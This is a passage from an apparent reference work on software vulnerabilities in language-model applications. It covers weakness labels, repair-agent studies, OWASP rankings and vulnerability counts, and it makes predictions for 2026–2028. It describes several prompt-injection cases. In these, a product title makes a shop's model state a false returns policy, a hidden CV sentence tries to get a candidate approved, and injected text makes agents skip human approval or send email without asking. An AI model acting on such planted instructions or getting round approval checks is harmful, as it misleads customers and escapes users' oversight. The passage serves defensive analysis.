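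Some applications are harder to classify. Microsoft's advisory lists files written by a language model among the risky ones. If an application asks a model to write a .prompty file and then loads it, an attacker could also exploit the flaw through prompt injection. Exploiting the flaw in the package still doesn't require a model, because other attackers can supply the file themselves. But if an application loads only model-written files, an attacker would have to go through the model.

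Microsoft fixed the package by limiting templates to the data they are given and blocking function calls. The fix works for both kinds of application because the template engine processes hostile text the same way regardless of who wrote it.

### What the weakness labels show

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness in the code when they compared the 295 GitHub advisories in their collection with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of weakness types. The advisories used 99 different CWE numbers. Code injection was the most common, with 24 advisories, followed by unsafe deserialization and command injection with 22 each.

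*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, also concludes from 50 GitHub advisories that language model software has no entirely new classes of vulnerability, but that a model can make the consequences of old ones worse. Of these advisories, 21 were for applications built around a language model, where the most common problem was server-side request forgery, followed by cross-site scripting. The other 29 were for inference frameworks, the programs that run models, and mostly involved crashes, memory errors and unsafe deserialization.

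The researchers counted three of the application flaws as specific to language models. These flaws exposed a token for a model server, users' chats and an API key, and all three came from missing permission checks. The researchers based this label on what a flaw affected, such as chats, rather than on whether the attack needed a model, so the three cases provide little evidence about whether involving a model creates a new class of flaw.

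A larger study also found mostly old problems. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 529 vulnerabilities in 75 language model projects from January 2023 to October 2024. Almost a quarter were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder by altering a file path. Half of the 529 were in the application layer, which includes chat interfaces and agent frameworks.

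This is good evidence that most recorded flaws are familiar, but weaker evidence that none are new. CWE labels come from a fixed catalogue, so someone labeling an unfamiliar flaw will tend to pick the closest existing type. The label can be correct and still omit the model's role, as in the spacy-llm advisory.

The catalogue does have an entry for this problem, CWE-1426, which covers failures to validate the output of a generative model. Wang and colleagues assigned it to 28 of their 529 vulnerabilities, or 5% of the total and about a fifth of the injection flaws. The true share may be higher, because other flaws that depend on model output could have a more traditional label.

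Missing labels are harder to interpret. In the study by Gomez-Rangel and colleagues, 15 of the 29 framework advisories had no CWE number. Some concerned features that ordinary web software doesn't have, such as prefix caching, which reuses work when prompts begin with the same text. If several customers share a cache, an unusually fast response could reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. But learning secrets from response times is an old technique, and this attack doesn't depend on what the model writes, even though the feature is specific to language models. Other unlabeled advisories described ordinary memory errors.

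### Several labels for one attack

To learn more about the model's role, Shifat and colleagues randomly selected 100 advisories and labeled them by hand with the 2025 OWASP risk categories. Each advisory could have more than one label.

| OWASP category | Advisories (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
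| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

Supply chain risks come from the outside models, data, tools and libraries that an application relies on. The category probably ranks first because the sample came from GitHub advisories, which cover packages that other developers install. Almost any flaw in such a package could become a supply chain problem for somebody. This doesn't mean that 44% of attacks on working applications would begin with a supply chain flaw.

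The combinations of labels are more informative. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and 10 of the 12 with improper output handling also had prompt injection. Seven advisories had both of those labels and excessive agency, the same combination as in the refund attack on the support page.

The same advisories have conventional weakness labels. For example, eight of the 20 excessive agency cases involved command injection. The OWASP labels help explain how an attacker can reach these weaknesses, but GitHub advisories normally lack them, so trends in these flaws are also hard to measure.

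### Are these flaws harder to fix?

Ma, Rong and colleagues found that repair agents fixed flaws that need a model less often than other flaws in the same software. This suggests that needing a model is not the only way these flaws differ from ordinary ones. On average, the 20 combinations of agents and models fixed 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, a rate 10.8 percentage points lower than for the LLM-ecosystem flaws. A repair counted as successful only if the patch stopped every test attack and the feature still worked.

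The difference depends heavily on what the application does with the model's output. Averaging the study's results over all 20 combinations gives these rates:

| What the application does with the output | Flaws | Average repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code | 20 | 34% |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | 12% |
| Uses it to select or fill in a tool call | 7 | 9% |
| Displays it | 4 | 8% |
| Parses it or passes it to other functions | 3 | 55% |
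| LLM-ecosystem flaws, for comparison | 75 | 37% |

The agents fixed flaws involving model-written code almost as often as LLM-ecosystem flaws. The researchers suggest that flaws involving model-written code are easier to fix because the dangerous line, such as a call to Python's eval function, is easy to find. For a query or a tool call, the agent also has to work out which outputs the application should still accept. But the groups are very small, and the rate for displayed output is based on only four flaws.

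Differences between projects may explain part of the gap. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for flaws that need a model. Adjusting for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, barely changed this figure, but adjusting for all the factors together reduced it to 22%.

Human developers also changed more code to fix LLM-in-the-loop flaws, with a median of 43 lines per patch, compared with 14 for LLM-ecosystem flaws. A typical patch in both groups still affected only one file.

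The paper also reports that agents repaired these flaws 15.5 percentage points less often than conventional ones. That comparison is much weaker because the conventional figure averages only seven published scores, six of them from a benchmark of general software bugs rather than security flaws. The study also doesn't include today's strongest models, so current repair rates are probably higher for every group.

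The correct fix can still be conventional. In one case, the LlamaIndex framework let a model write queries for SQLite, a small database program, and a malicious query could create files on the server. An agent tried to fix this by rejecting queries that contained certain words, but this also blocked harmless queries that used a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead configured SQLite to block the dangerous operation, however the query was written.

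In another case, the chat application ChuanhuChatGPT displayed model-written HTML without cleaning it. The agent's patch cleaned most messages but missed some that reached the page by another path. The developers cleaned all messages just before display. In both cases, the agent tried to recognize bad output from the model, while the developers secured the point where the application used that output.

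Instead of using a live model, the researchers fed each application fixed hostile outputs based on the original attacks and checked what it did with them. This works because the defect at the sink behaves the same way wherever the text came from. But the study can't show how often a current model would produce that text, which matters a lot for the actual risk.

### Flaws that the studies probably missed

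All these studies rely entirely or heavily on open-source software. They can't include flaws in the shop's own refund handler, and they would mostly miss flaws in a commercial vendor's help-desk software. Yet model calls in such software are the most likely to affect real customers and involve money.

Bug bounties also influence what researchers find. Ma, Rong and colleagues took their components from Huntr, and 397 of the 597 reports that Wang and colleagues initially selected came from the same platform. Bounty hunters have a reason to look for flaws they can easily demonstrate. A path traversal attack usually works every time, but a prompt injection might work once in 20 attempts and then fail when the developer switches models.

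The studies also share sources. Two rely on Huntr and most use GitHub advisories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The samples that were read most closely are also small. Shifat and colleagues found excessive agency in 20% of the advisories they labeled by hand, but with sampling error alone, the share among all 260 eligible advisories could easily be about 14% or 26%.

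The format of the records also favors the view that these flaws are ordinary. An advisory normally names a package, the affected versions and, if possible, a fix, which suits a command injection flaw. But if an outside seller's product title causes the shop's model to send buyers a message that the shop doesn't accept returns, there may be no faulty package to name and no line of code to correct. None of the 100 hand-labeled advisories involved misinformation or system prompt leakage, and Shifat and colleagues suggest that reporting practices may be the reason.

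### An old weakness and a new route

The two views are compatible because they describe different parts of an attack. The weakness at the sink is usually a familiar one, but the attacker can reach it by a new route.

| Case | Weakness at the sink | How the hostile text arrives | Needs a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's math component | Code injection | The model writes it as Python code | Yes |
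| LlamaIndex's database queries | SQL injection | The model writes it as a query | Yes |
| vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder | Code injection | The model puts it in a tool call | Yes |
| Prompty | Template injection | The application loads a hostile file | No |
| False returns policy on the support page | None | A product title influences the answer | Yes |

In the first three cases, developers can fix the flaw at the sink with conventional methods, without solving prompt injection. But to find the flaw, a reviewer must recognize that the model's output is untrusted, and one who checks only the text from users could miss it.

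The false returns policy is the best argument for a distinct class of flaw. Even if the page encoded the answer correctly and the database enforced every permission, the buyer would still get a false answer. The same is true when a seller's text causes an unwanted action that the buyer has permission to take. In both cases, the developer let the model's output decide something and an outsider influenced that decision, without any sink failing in the usual sense. These cases are also the least likely to have a public vulnerability record, so their absence from the studies is weak evidence of how common they are.

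The shop therefore needs two kinds of checks. A dependency scanner can find an outdated copy of Prompty by comparing installed packages with published advisories. The shop has to test its handler itself, and Ma, Rong and colleagues recommend covering both hostile model outputs and normal use. A developer could write a basic test without calling a model, by checking that the handler rejects a refund call for someone else's order and issues the refund when the call is valid.

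## How should wider adoption change the mix of flaws?

The closest precedent for the spread of model calls is probably the spread of web applications in the early 2000s, when developers connected many databases and user accounts to web pages. Within about five years, different types of vulnerability dominated the public records, though those records are easy to misread.

### When web flaws overtook buffer overflows

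The buffer overflow used to be the most common type of vulnerability in the CVE catalogue. It happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker can sometimes use the excess data to take control of the program. Christey and Martin (2007), researchers at MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, sorted 18,809 records from 2001 to 2006 by type. The percentages below are shares of each year's records.

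| Type | 2001 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | Records in 2001 | Records in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2.2% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 18.5% | 31 | 1,282 |
| SQL injection | 0.4% | 5.6% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 6 | 944 |
| PHP remote file inclusion | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 13.1% | 1 | 913 |
| Buffer overflow | 19.5% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 279 | 541 |

Cross-site scripting and SQL injection both overtook buffer overflows in 2005. A year later, so did remote file inclusion, in which an attacker gets a website written in PHP to load and run a file from elsewhere. The number of buffer overflows recorded each year still almost doubled over the period. Their share fell only because the total number of records grew nearly fivefold.

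The growth of the web explains part of this change, but Christey and Martin also point to how easy the new flaws were to find. A beginner could test for SQL injection by typing a quotation mark into a form. There were also many free web applications to test, often written by inexperienced programmers, and some had hardly any users. In Dark Reading's *Hot New OS Flaw*, Ptacek of the security firm Matasano argued that CVE counts alone can't support conclusions about software security. The MITRE data doesn't include the number of web applications, so it can't show how much of the rise came from adoption and how much from the flaws being easy to find.

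The pattern also depended on the type of software. In advisories from operating system vendors, buffer overflows ranked first every year. They still made up 16.1% of records in 2006, compared with 1.6% for SQL injection, so those advisories showed little of the change.

Some flaws were common in practice but almost absent from CVE records. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to another site. CVE had only five records of it in 2006, less than 0.1% of the total, yet security consultants regularly found the flaw in their clients' applications. Scanners had trouble detecting it, and Christey and Martin suspected that other researchers weren't looking for it. They expected many more reports once researchers started looking. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) counts 1,750 uses of the cross-site request forgery label in a dataset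 of 39,080 records.

### What happened once developers had a fix

Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection regardless of what the attacker types, because the value never becomes part of the command. In a book on secure and reliable systems, Google explains that an application is safe from SQL injection if all its queries consist only of code the developer controls, with outside input supplied separately. Safe web templates similarly protect against cross-site scripting by encoding each value before inserting it in the page.

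At first, developers had to remember to use these methods every time. Frameworks and libraries later made them the default. *Safe Coding* (2025), from Google's security engineering team, traces code injection to developers who unknowingly break the conditions that common functions depend on. One such condition is that text run as SQL must come from a trusted source. A library can enforce this by refusing any query text that isn't in the developer's own source code. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that safe defaults brought some common types of defect close to zero across hundreds of applications at Google.

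SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, behind cross-site scripting, although David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites. In the 2025 dataset, the number of records rose by almost 1,000 for SQL injection and by more than 3,000 for cross-site scripting.

Both accounts can be true. CVE covers software that people distribute, including small projects with few users, but not the custom code behind a particular website. Large sites may have nearly eliminated SQL injection while researchers keep finding it in obscure plug-ins. MITRE (2025) also ranked weaknesses by how often they appear in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. SQL injection didn't make the top ten, and cross-site scripting came tenth. MITRE suggests that some weaknesses are easy for code scanners to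 find, which could raise their counts without making them more useful to attackers.

Part of the rise also came from more complete labeling. The organizations that publish CVE records labeled the weakness in 67% of them in the 2025 dataset, up from 53% a year earlier. So the number of labeled records can keep rising even when a fix works well.

### Why prompt injection has no equivalent fix

Around 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C of the NCSC argued in December 2025 that this comparison is dangerous because it implies that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way.

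He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for an interview. If the system only stored the CV in a database, a parameterized query would make the hidden sentence harmless, because a database can store text without interpreting it. But a model has to process the whole text, including the hidden sentence, to score the CV.

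David C regards training, markers and filters as attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't make, and he concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. His argument depends on how current models work, so a different design could change that conclusion.

The best reply is that an application can be safe even if its model isn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so their design patterns restrict what an agent can do. Aviation and banking systems also have to tolerate their users' mistakes, so building safeguards around an unreliable component isn't unusual.

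David C largely accepts this reply and recommends the paper to developers. He also likes a rule, similar to NVIDIA's, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. He says that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not be suitable for a language model. On the shop's support page, checks in the handler can stop a false refund but not a false answer about returns.

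Output handling flaws should become rarer per application sooner than disclosure and excessive agency flaws, because frameworks can fix many of them by default. For example, a database library that accepts only queries from the developer's source code would reject a query written by a model, just as it would reject one written by a customer. Preventing disclosure and excessive agency depends more on decisions specific to each application. A framework can pass along a customer's identity, but the developer must still decide which order records that customer may see and how large a refund the shop will automate.

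### A simple model of the records

The following model is this reference's own reasoning, not a published result. For any period, the expected number of records in a category is:

sum over application types of (number of applications × flaws per application × chance that someone finds a flaw and records it under that category)

This is true by definition, but it helps separate changes that have the same effect on the total. If the number of records doubles, there may be twice as many applications, developers may have become more careless, or researchers may have started looking harder.

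The example below has three types of application, and all its numbers are invented. Text-only applications send a user's message to a model and display the answer. Retrieval applications also put documents or records in the prompt. Tool-using applications do both and let the model's output trigger actions.

| Application type | Early number | Later number | Output handling flaws per 100 | Disclosure flaws per 100 | Agency flaws per 100 |
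|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 800 | 1,600 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 150 | 1,200 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Tool-using | 50 | 1,200 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Output handling flaws are equally common in all three types, because all three display or process the model's answer. Disclosure flaws are more common where the prompt contains other people's data, and agency flaws require tools. For simplicity, suppose someone finds every flaw and records it under only one category.

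The early disclosure total is 800 × 0.01 + 150 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.05 = 18 records. The same calculation gives the other totals. The last column shows what happens if safer frameworks also halve the rate of output handling flaws.

| Category | Early | Later | Later, with safer frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output handling | 40 (66%) | 160 (43%) | 80 (28%) |
| Disclosure | 18 (30%) | 136 (37%) | 136 (47%) |
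| Agency | 3 (5%) | 72 (20%) | 72 (25%) |
| Total | 61 | 368 | 288 |

Output handling records quadruple, but their share falls from 66% to 43%, much as the share of buffer overflows fell while their number grew. The share falls because retrieval and tool-using applications, which have additional kinds of flaws, have become more common, while output handling itself hasn't changed. Agency records grow 24-fold because the number of tool-using applications also grows 24-fold.

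Even when safer frameworks halve the flaw rate, there are still twice as many output handling records as at the start. A reader could conclude from that count alone that the frameworks had failed, or from the share alone, which is now 28%, that the problem was shrinking.

If all three types of application had grown fourfold instead, the later totals would have been 160, 72 and 12, which is four times as many records in every category but the same shares as before. Shares change only when the mix of applications, the flaw rates or the chances of finding and recording a flaw change.

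Changes in how often flaws are recorded can easily hide a real trend. Suppose that at the later date people find and record only one in ten agency flaws, perhaps because most are in private code. Agency then has about seven records instead of 72, and its share falls from 5% to just over 2%, even though the actual number of agency flaws rose 24-fold. Cross-site request forgery was probably in a similar position in 2006.

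Public vulnerability records also count flaws by product, not by installation. If ten thousand shops install the same plug-in and it has one flaw, that flaw normally gets one CVE record. For these records, the number of applications in the formula means the number of different products that researchers can examine. Incident records are closer to a count of installations, since each affected shop could report its own loss. Wider use of a few popular products could therefore cause many more incidents while adding hardly any CVE records.

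### Choosing a fair test

The available weakness labels don't work well for the simplest test, which would be to count them over time. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, in mid-October 2026. vuln.today's page on the same weakness, whose newest entry is from November 6, listed only 17, even though five of them came out after GCVE's count. One of the 17 concerns a building-control installer that can load an attacker's file in place of the real one. It seems unrelated to language models and may be mislabeled.

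The label for unchecked model output, CWE-1426, is also rare. *CWE-1426*, a page on a small vulnerability tracker, listed only three vulnerabilities with that label by May 2026. The earlier studies found far more such flaws by reading the advisories, so most of these flaws evidently have a different label.

Excessive agency is even harder to count. *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, from MITRE, lists the term as another name for CWE-250, which covers any program that runs with more privileges than it needs. MITRE's 2025 dataset had 88 records under CWE-250, and the label alone doesn't show which of them involved AI. MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible.

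Counting methods change too. MITRE's older method would have counted CWE-250 and other narrow labels toward a broader one, CWE-269, giving it 633 records in 2025 instead of the 219 it had under the new method. The labels are also changing. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 of the CWE list on October 28, with 16 new weaknesses and three withdrawn ones.

NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database and has long added severity scores and weakness labels to its CVE records. It has been unable to clear a backlog that began in early 2024, so it moved the waiting records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports an exception for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the publisher has already supplied one.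 A study that relies on NIST's labels could therefore find a change in 2026 that came from NIST's workload.

A fairer test would have people read each year's advisories, which they could find with the GitHub keyword search that Shifat and colleagues ran for 2025. The reviewers would keep only flaws that could not occur without a model, because Ma, Rong and colleagues found that most flaws in this software are conventional. They would then give each remaining flaw one or more OWASP labels, using the 2026 definitions for every year.

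The predictions below compare advisories published in 2026 with those published in 2028. If the use of model calls doubles each year, as Datadog's data roughly suggest for agent frameworks, it will grow fourfold in those two years, as in the worked example. The number of public products may grow more slowly, so the test should count them too.

OWASP's 2026 list, which SC Media summarizes, already ranks excessive agency third and improper output handling tenth. Those rankings were public before these predictions were made, so they can't count as a successful test of the predictions.

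The samples will also be small. With 100 relevant flaws in each year, a category's share could easily differ by 14 percentage points between years by chance. The predictions about shares therefore require a change of at least 15 points. If there are far fewer than 100 flaws, even a change of that size won't be enough to rule out chance.

### Output handling: more records, smaller share

In the collection by Ma, Rong and colleagues, about 83% of the flaws that need a model involved output handling rather than tool calls. Some of these flaws could also count as excessive agency, and the collection isn't representative, but the figure suggests that the output-handling share has plenty of room to fall.

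The prediction is that there will be more output handling flaws in 2028 than in 2026, but that they will make up a smaller share of all flaws that need a model, by at least 15 percentage points. If the share stays the same or rises, the prediction is wrong. A fall of less than 15 points would be inconclusive.

The prediction could fail because new sinks appear faster than frameworks can secure them, and each new place that displays or runs model output needs its own protection. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 category now also covers command-line terminals, where hidden control characters in the output can cause harm, and programs that automatically fetch addresses in a model's answer.

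The number of flaws could also fall below the 2026 level, which would refute the first half of the prediction. If researchers were still looking for flaws, the drop would be good news, because it would mean that safer frameworks had more than offset the growth in applications.

### Disclosure: more leaks of retrieved data

Disclosure flaws should grow faster than output-handling flaws, because retrieval gives a model more data to leak. But the expected change in disclosure's share is small. In the worked example, it rises by about seven percentage points, which the test could easily miss.

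A better test is what the applications leak. By 2028, more than half of the disclosure flaws that need a model should expose retrieved documents, database records, saved memories or tool results. The prediction fails if most of them expose training data or the developer's own instructions, or if disclosure flaws have clearly grown more slowly than output-handling flaws while retrieval has spread.

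This prediction is less certain than it looks, because many retrieval flaws will be in private code, such as the shop's own handler. If public products rarely handle that kind of data, their advisories could mostly describe other leaks even as retrieval flaws expose more data in businesses.

### Excessive agency: the fastest growth

Excessive agency should gain the most, because developers are giving models more tools and supervising them less. Its share of flaws that need a model should rise by at least 15 percentage points between 2026 and 2028. This prediction would be wrong if the share stayed the same or fell while a larger proportion of public products used tools. It would also fail if tool use didn't spread, but then the mistake would be in the assumption about adoption.

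Human approval is the most obvious defense, and Amazon's Strands Agents Tools shows how it can fail. This package lets an agent run commands, normally after a person approves them, but a hostile prompt could make the model use a setting that skipped approval. vuln.today lists this flaw on August 3, 2026, with a fix in version 0.8.0. Three weeks later, GCVE recorded a similar flaw in the package's Python tool. An attacker could get the model to pass the setting through another tool that runs several actions together. Amazon fixed this flaw in version 0.8.5.

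The approval check in OpenHuman, a desktop assistant, treated any tool call made outside a chat as already authorized. Background agents ran every 20 minutes and read material from connected services such as Gmail and Slack, so an outsider's message could cause them to send or forward email without asking the user. Even thorough testing of the chat could have missed this flaw.

Both projects fixed these flaws, and frameworks could prevent many similar ones by preventing the model from changing approval settings. If this protection quickly becomes standard, the flaw rate could fall enough to offset the growth in tool use. The prediction assumes this will take longer than two years.

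These cases also show that a reader who relied only on the "prompt injection" label would miss three agency flaws. Both trackers list the Amazon flaws under prompt injection, and vuln.today does the same for OpenHuman's. The label describes how the attacker gets in, but in each case the developers fixed a problem with what the agent could do without permission.

### Unbounded consumption: longer chains

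The worked example leaves out unbounded consumption because its share could rise or fall. Tool-using applications can make many model calls for one request, and reasoning models can produce very long answers. But lower prices reduce the damage, and a framework can fairly easily include a default limit on calls or tokens.

The type of attack is easier to predict. In 2028, more than half of the consumption flaws that need a model should depend on repeated model calls, growing tool results or long reasoning, and there should be more flaws of this kind than in 2026. The prediction fails if most cases involve a plain flood of requests or one oversized message, or if the number of flaws doesn't rise.

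This test should exclude stolen API keys, because a thief who calls the model provider directly doesn't need a flaw in the application's use of a model. A missing spending limit at one shop is also unlikely to get a CVE record. Billing data from model providers would be much better evidence, if the providers published it.

### Prompt injection: still no complete fix

Prompt injection needs a separate prediction because it usually leads to another flaw. An injection that leaks a customer's address also counts as disclosure, and one that triggers a refund also counts as excessive agency. Prompt injection's share doesn't have to fall when the shares of disclosure and excessive agency rise, because the same incident can count under both flaws.

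If David C is right, no leading model will reliably resist prompt injection through training and filters alone by the end of 2028. Researchers who can adapt their attacks and make at least 100 attempts at each task should still succeed against every such model in some realistic applications. Two independent teams could refute this if all their attacks on one model failed across a wide range of applications. Failure in one restricted setting wouldn't be enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 already resisted every attempt in one setting but not in another.

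The number of advisories that involve prompt injection should also be higher in 2028 than in 2026. SQL injection peaked more than a decade after its first public description, and prompt injection got its name only in 2022. A clear fall in the number would count against this prediction if more applications were reading untrusted text and researchers were still searching for flaws.

A rise in the number of records labeled CWE-1427 wouldn't be enough to confirm it. The label is new, and so few records have it that the count could increase tenfold just because more publishers start using it.

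Testing the reply to David C requires a different measurement, because safer designs might reduce the damage from injections without reducing their number. For each successful injection, reviewers could record whether it only changed an answer or also exposed someone else's data, ran code or triggered an action. If the more harmful outcomes became much rarer among applications with the same data and tools, that would be good evidence that the designs were working, even if attackers could still fool the models.

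## What do the vulnerability and incident records show?

The predictions compare 2026 with 2028, so nobody can properly test them yet, but records up to December 2026 can show whether things are moving in the predicted direction. The OWASP LLM Top 10 is a good place to start because its three editions cover the years in which model calls spread through ordinary software.

### Three editions of the OWASP list

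OWASP (2023) released the first edition in August 2023 and revised it in October. The ranks below come from that revision, from OWASP's website for 2025, and from the 2026 summary that SC Media produced in partnership with the OWASP project. Respan traces most of the changes in definition.

| Risk, by its 2026 name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Main change in definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2026 adds instructions hidden in images and audio |
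| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2026 includes leaks through tool calls, logs and response times |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Took over part of "insecure plugin design" in 2025 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Took over the rest of "insecure plugin design" in 2025 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Covered only training data at first |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Began as "model denial of service"; took over model theft in 2025 |
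| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Began as "overreliance" |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 | Began as "system prompt leakage" |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | None |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2026 adds terminals, automatically fetched links and insecure code from assistants |

On the 2026 list, unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest. Since 2023, excessive agency has risen the most, by five places, while unbounded consumption is still two places below its 2023 position.

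Some of these moves in rank may come from changed definitions. In 2023, insecure plugin design ranked seventh, one place above excessive agency. OWASP then dropped insecure plugin design and moved the part about what a tool is allowed to do into excessive agency. Voters worried about plugins therefore had a reason to rank the enlarged category higher, even if they thought the danger was the same.

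Output handling fell eight places even though OWASP widened its definition. A lower rank doesn't mean there are fewer flaws. Advait Patel, who created a related OWASP tool, told the security company ReversingLabs that output handling "dropped because everything above it got more urgent".

### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

For the first edition, OWASP's contributors wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds to choose ten. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. The 2025 ranking also relied on votes alone.

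For 2026, the project collected 7,714 incidents and used automated classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the final ranking and incidents for about 25%. The project's leaders gave the votes more weight so that one unusual year of data couldn't override practitioners' judgment.

Rock Lambros, a co-leader of the edition, names the four sources in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026): the CVE catalogue, GitHub's advisories, OSV (a database of flaws in open-source software) and AIAAIC (a collection of reported harms from AI). The first three record vulnerabilities, which researchers often report before anyone exploits them, so many of the "incidents" were probably never attacks. One flaw can also appear in all three databases, so the total depends on how thoroughly OWASP removed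 duplicates.

The vote was much smaller than the incident collection, with roughly 29 practitioners taking part, according to RockCyber. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, but not all of them necessarily voted on the ranking. If voters were weighted equally with each other, and incidents likewise, one voter had about as much influence as 700 incidents.

The two measures barely agreed. RockCyber reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from -0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance.

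The votes and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but twelfth in the incident record, so OWASP must have sorted incidents into at least 12 categories, some of which didn't make the list.

OWASP can't simply have averaged the two ranks. Prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, where lower is better. Invicti reports that the vote and the record fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it ranked second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place ahead of prompt injection. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, which would let a big lead in the vote outweigh a low incident count.

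### Does a low count mean good defenses?

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, prompt injection deserves first place because companies would suffer many more attacks if they stopped defending against it.

That may be true, but the incident data can't confirm it, because they include only cases that somebody noticed and reported. Testing the explanation would require a count of blocked attempts, or a comparison of similar applications with strong and weak defenses. The evidence is not enough to support Invicti's conclusion that low counts mean the defenses are working.

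RockCyber argues that prompt injections fit poorly into CVE records because there is often no faulty version to name and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. Victims may also not notice the attack, because a manipulated model gives a fluent, confident answer and most monitoring checks for errors.

A rank of twelfth fits both explanations, but they have very different implications for the shop. If OWASP is right, few attacks succeed, whereas RockCyber's explanation means that many may succeed without anyone counting them.

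Well-known defenses also don't always lead to few records. Developers have had good protection against cross-site scripting for many years, yet cross-site scripting still tops MITRE's list. There would need to be some further reason for defenses to reduce records of prompt injection but not of cross-site scripting, especially since researchers using adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defenses they tried.

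Misinformation had the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and it ended up seventh. OWASP uses the term for false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person or another program, whether or not an attacker is involved. One example would be the shop's model inventing a returns policy that a customer then relies on.

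Much of misinformation's high rank probably comes from the AIAAIC reports, since Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation cases in the GitHub advisories they labeled by hand. If so, the rank depends heavily on how many AIAAIC reports OWASP included.

The security company Mend.io concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures are those that involve no attacker. A count of incidents can't establish this, because a thousand wrong answers about delivery dates may cost less than one stolen customer database.

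### Trend Micro's count to 2025

Security companies' own counts cover more years than OWASP's incident collection, but also a much wider range of products. For Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVE records, using keywords to find candidates and a language model to check them. They counted 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,130 came from 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while CVE records as a whole grew 17.9%.

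The table shows five of their eight subcategories. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools.

| Subcategory | Records, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors and other AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | Up 21.6% |
| Machine learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | Up 52.2% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | Up 80.4%, from 419 to 756 |
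| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% | Up 255.4%, from 74 to 263 |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% | From none to 95 |

The shares don't add up to 100% because one flaw can belong to several subcategories. All eight together come to 8,204.

More than half of these "AI vulnerabilities" involve hardware and its supporting software, where memory errors are the main problem. An attacker might use such an error to gain control of a machine that runs models, but the error has nothing to do with what a model writes. Even the subcategory for LLM tools includes many conventional flaws, such as path traversal.

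The number of flaws in LLM tools and applications grew fast, reaching 756 in 2025. Girnus and colleagues conclude that these flaws "now dominate", but they made up only 35% of all AI flaws that year.

The MCP figures also suggest that some records were misclassified. If 95 of the 102 records came from 2025 and none from 2024, the other seven must come from 2023 or earlier, before Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024. Seven records hardly affect the totals, but the classifier may have mislabeled others too.

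Trend Micro's data are weakest on the types of flaw, because only 664 of the 6,086 vulnerabilities (11%) had a CWE label. The most common label was cross-site scripting (62), followed by code injection (45) and unsafe deserialization (38). The top ten labels are all for conventional flaws, as in the advisory studies, but the unlabeled 89% could have a different mix.

### Kaspersky's count for 2026

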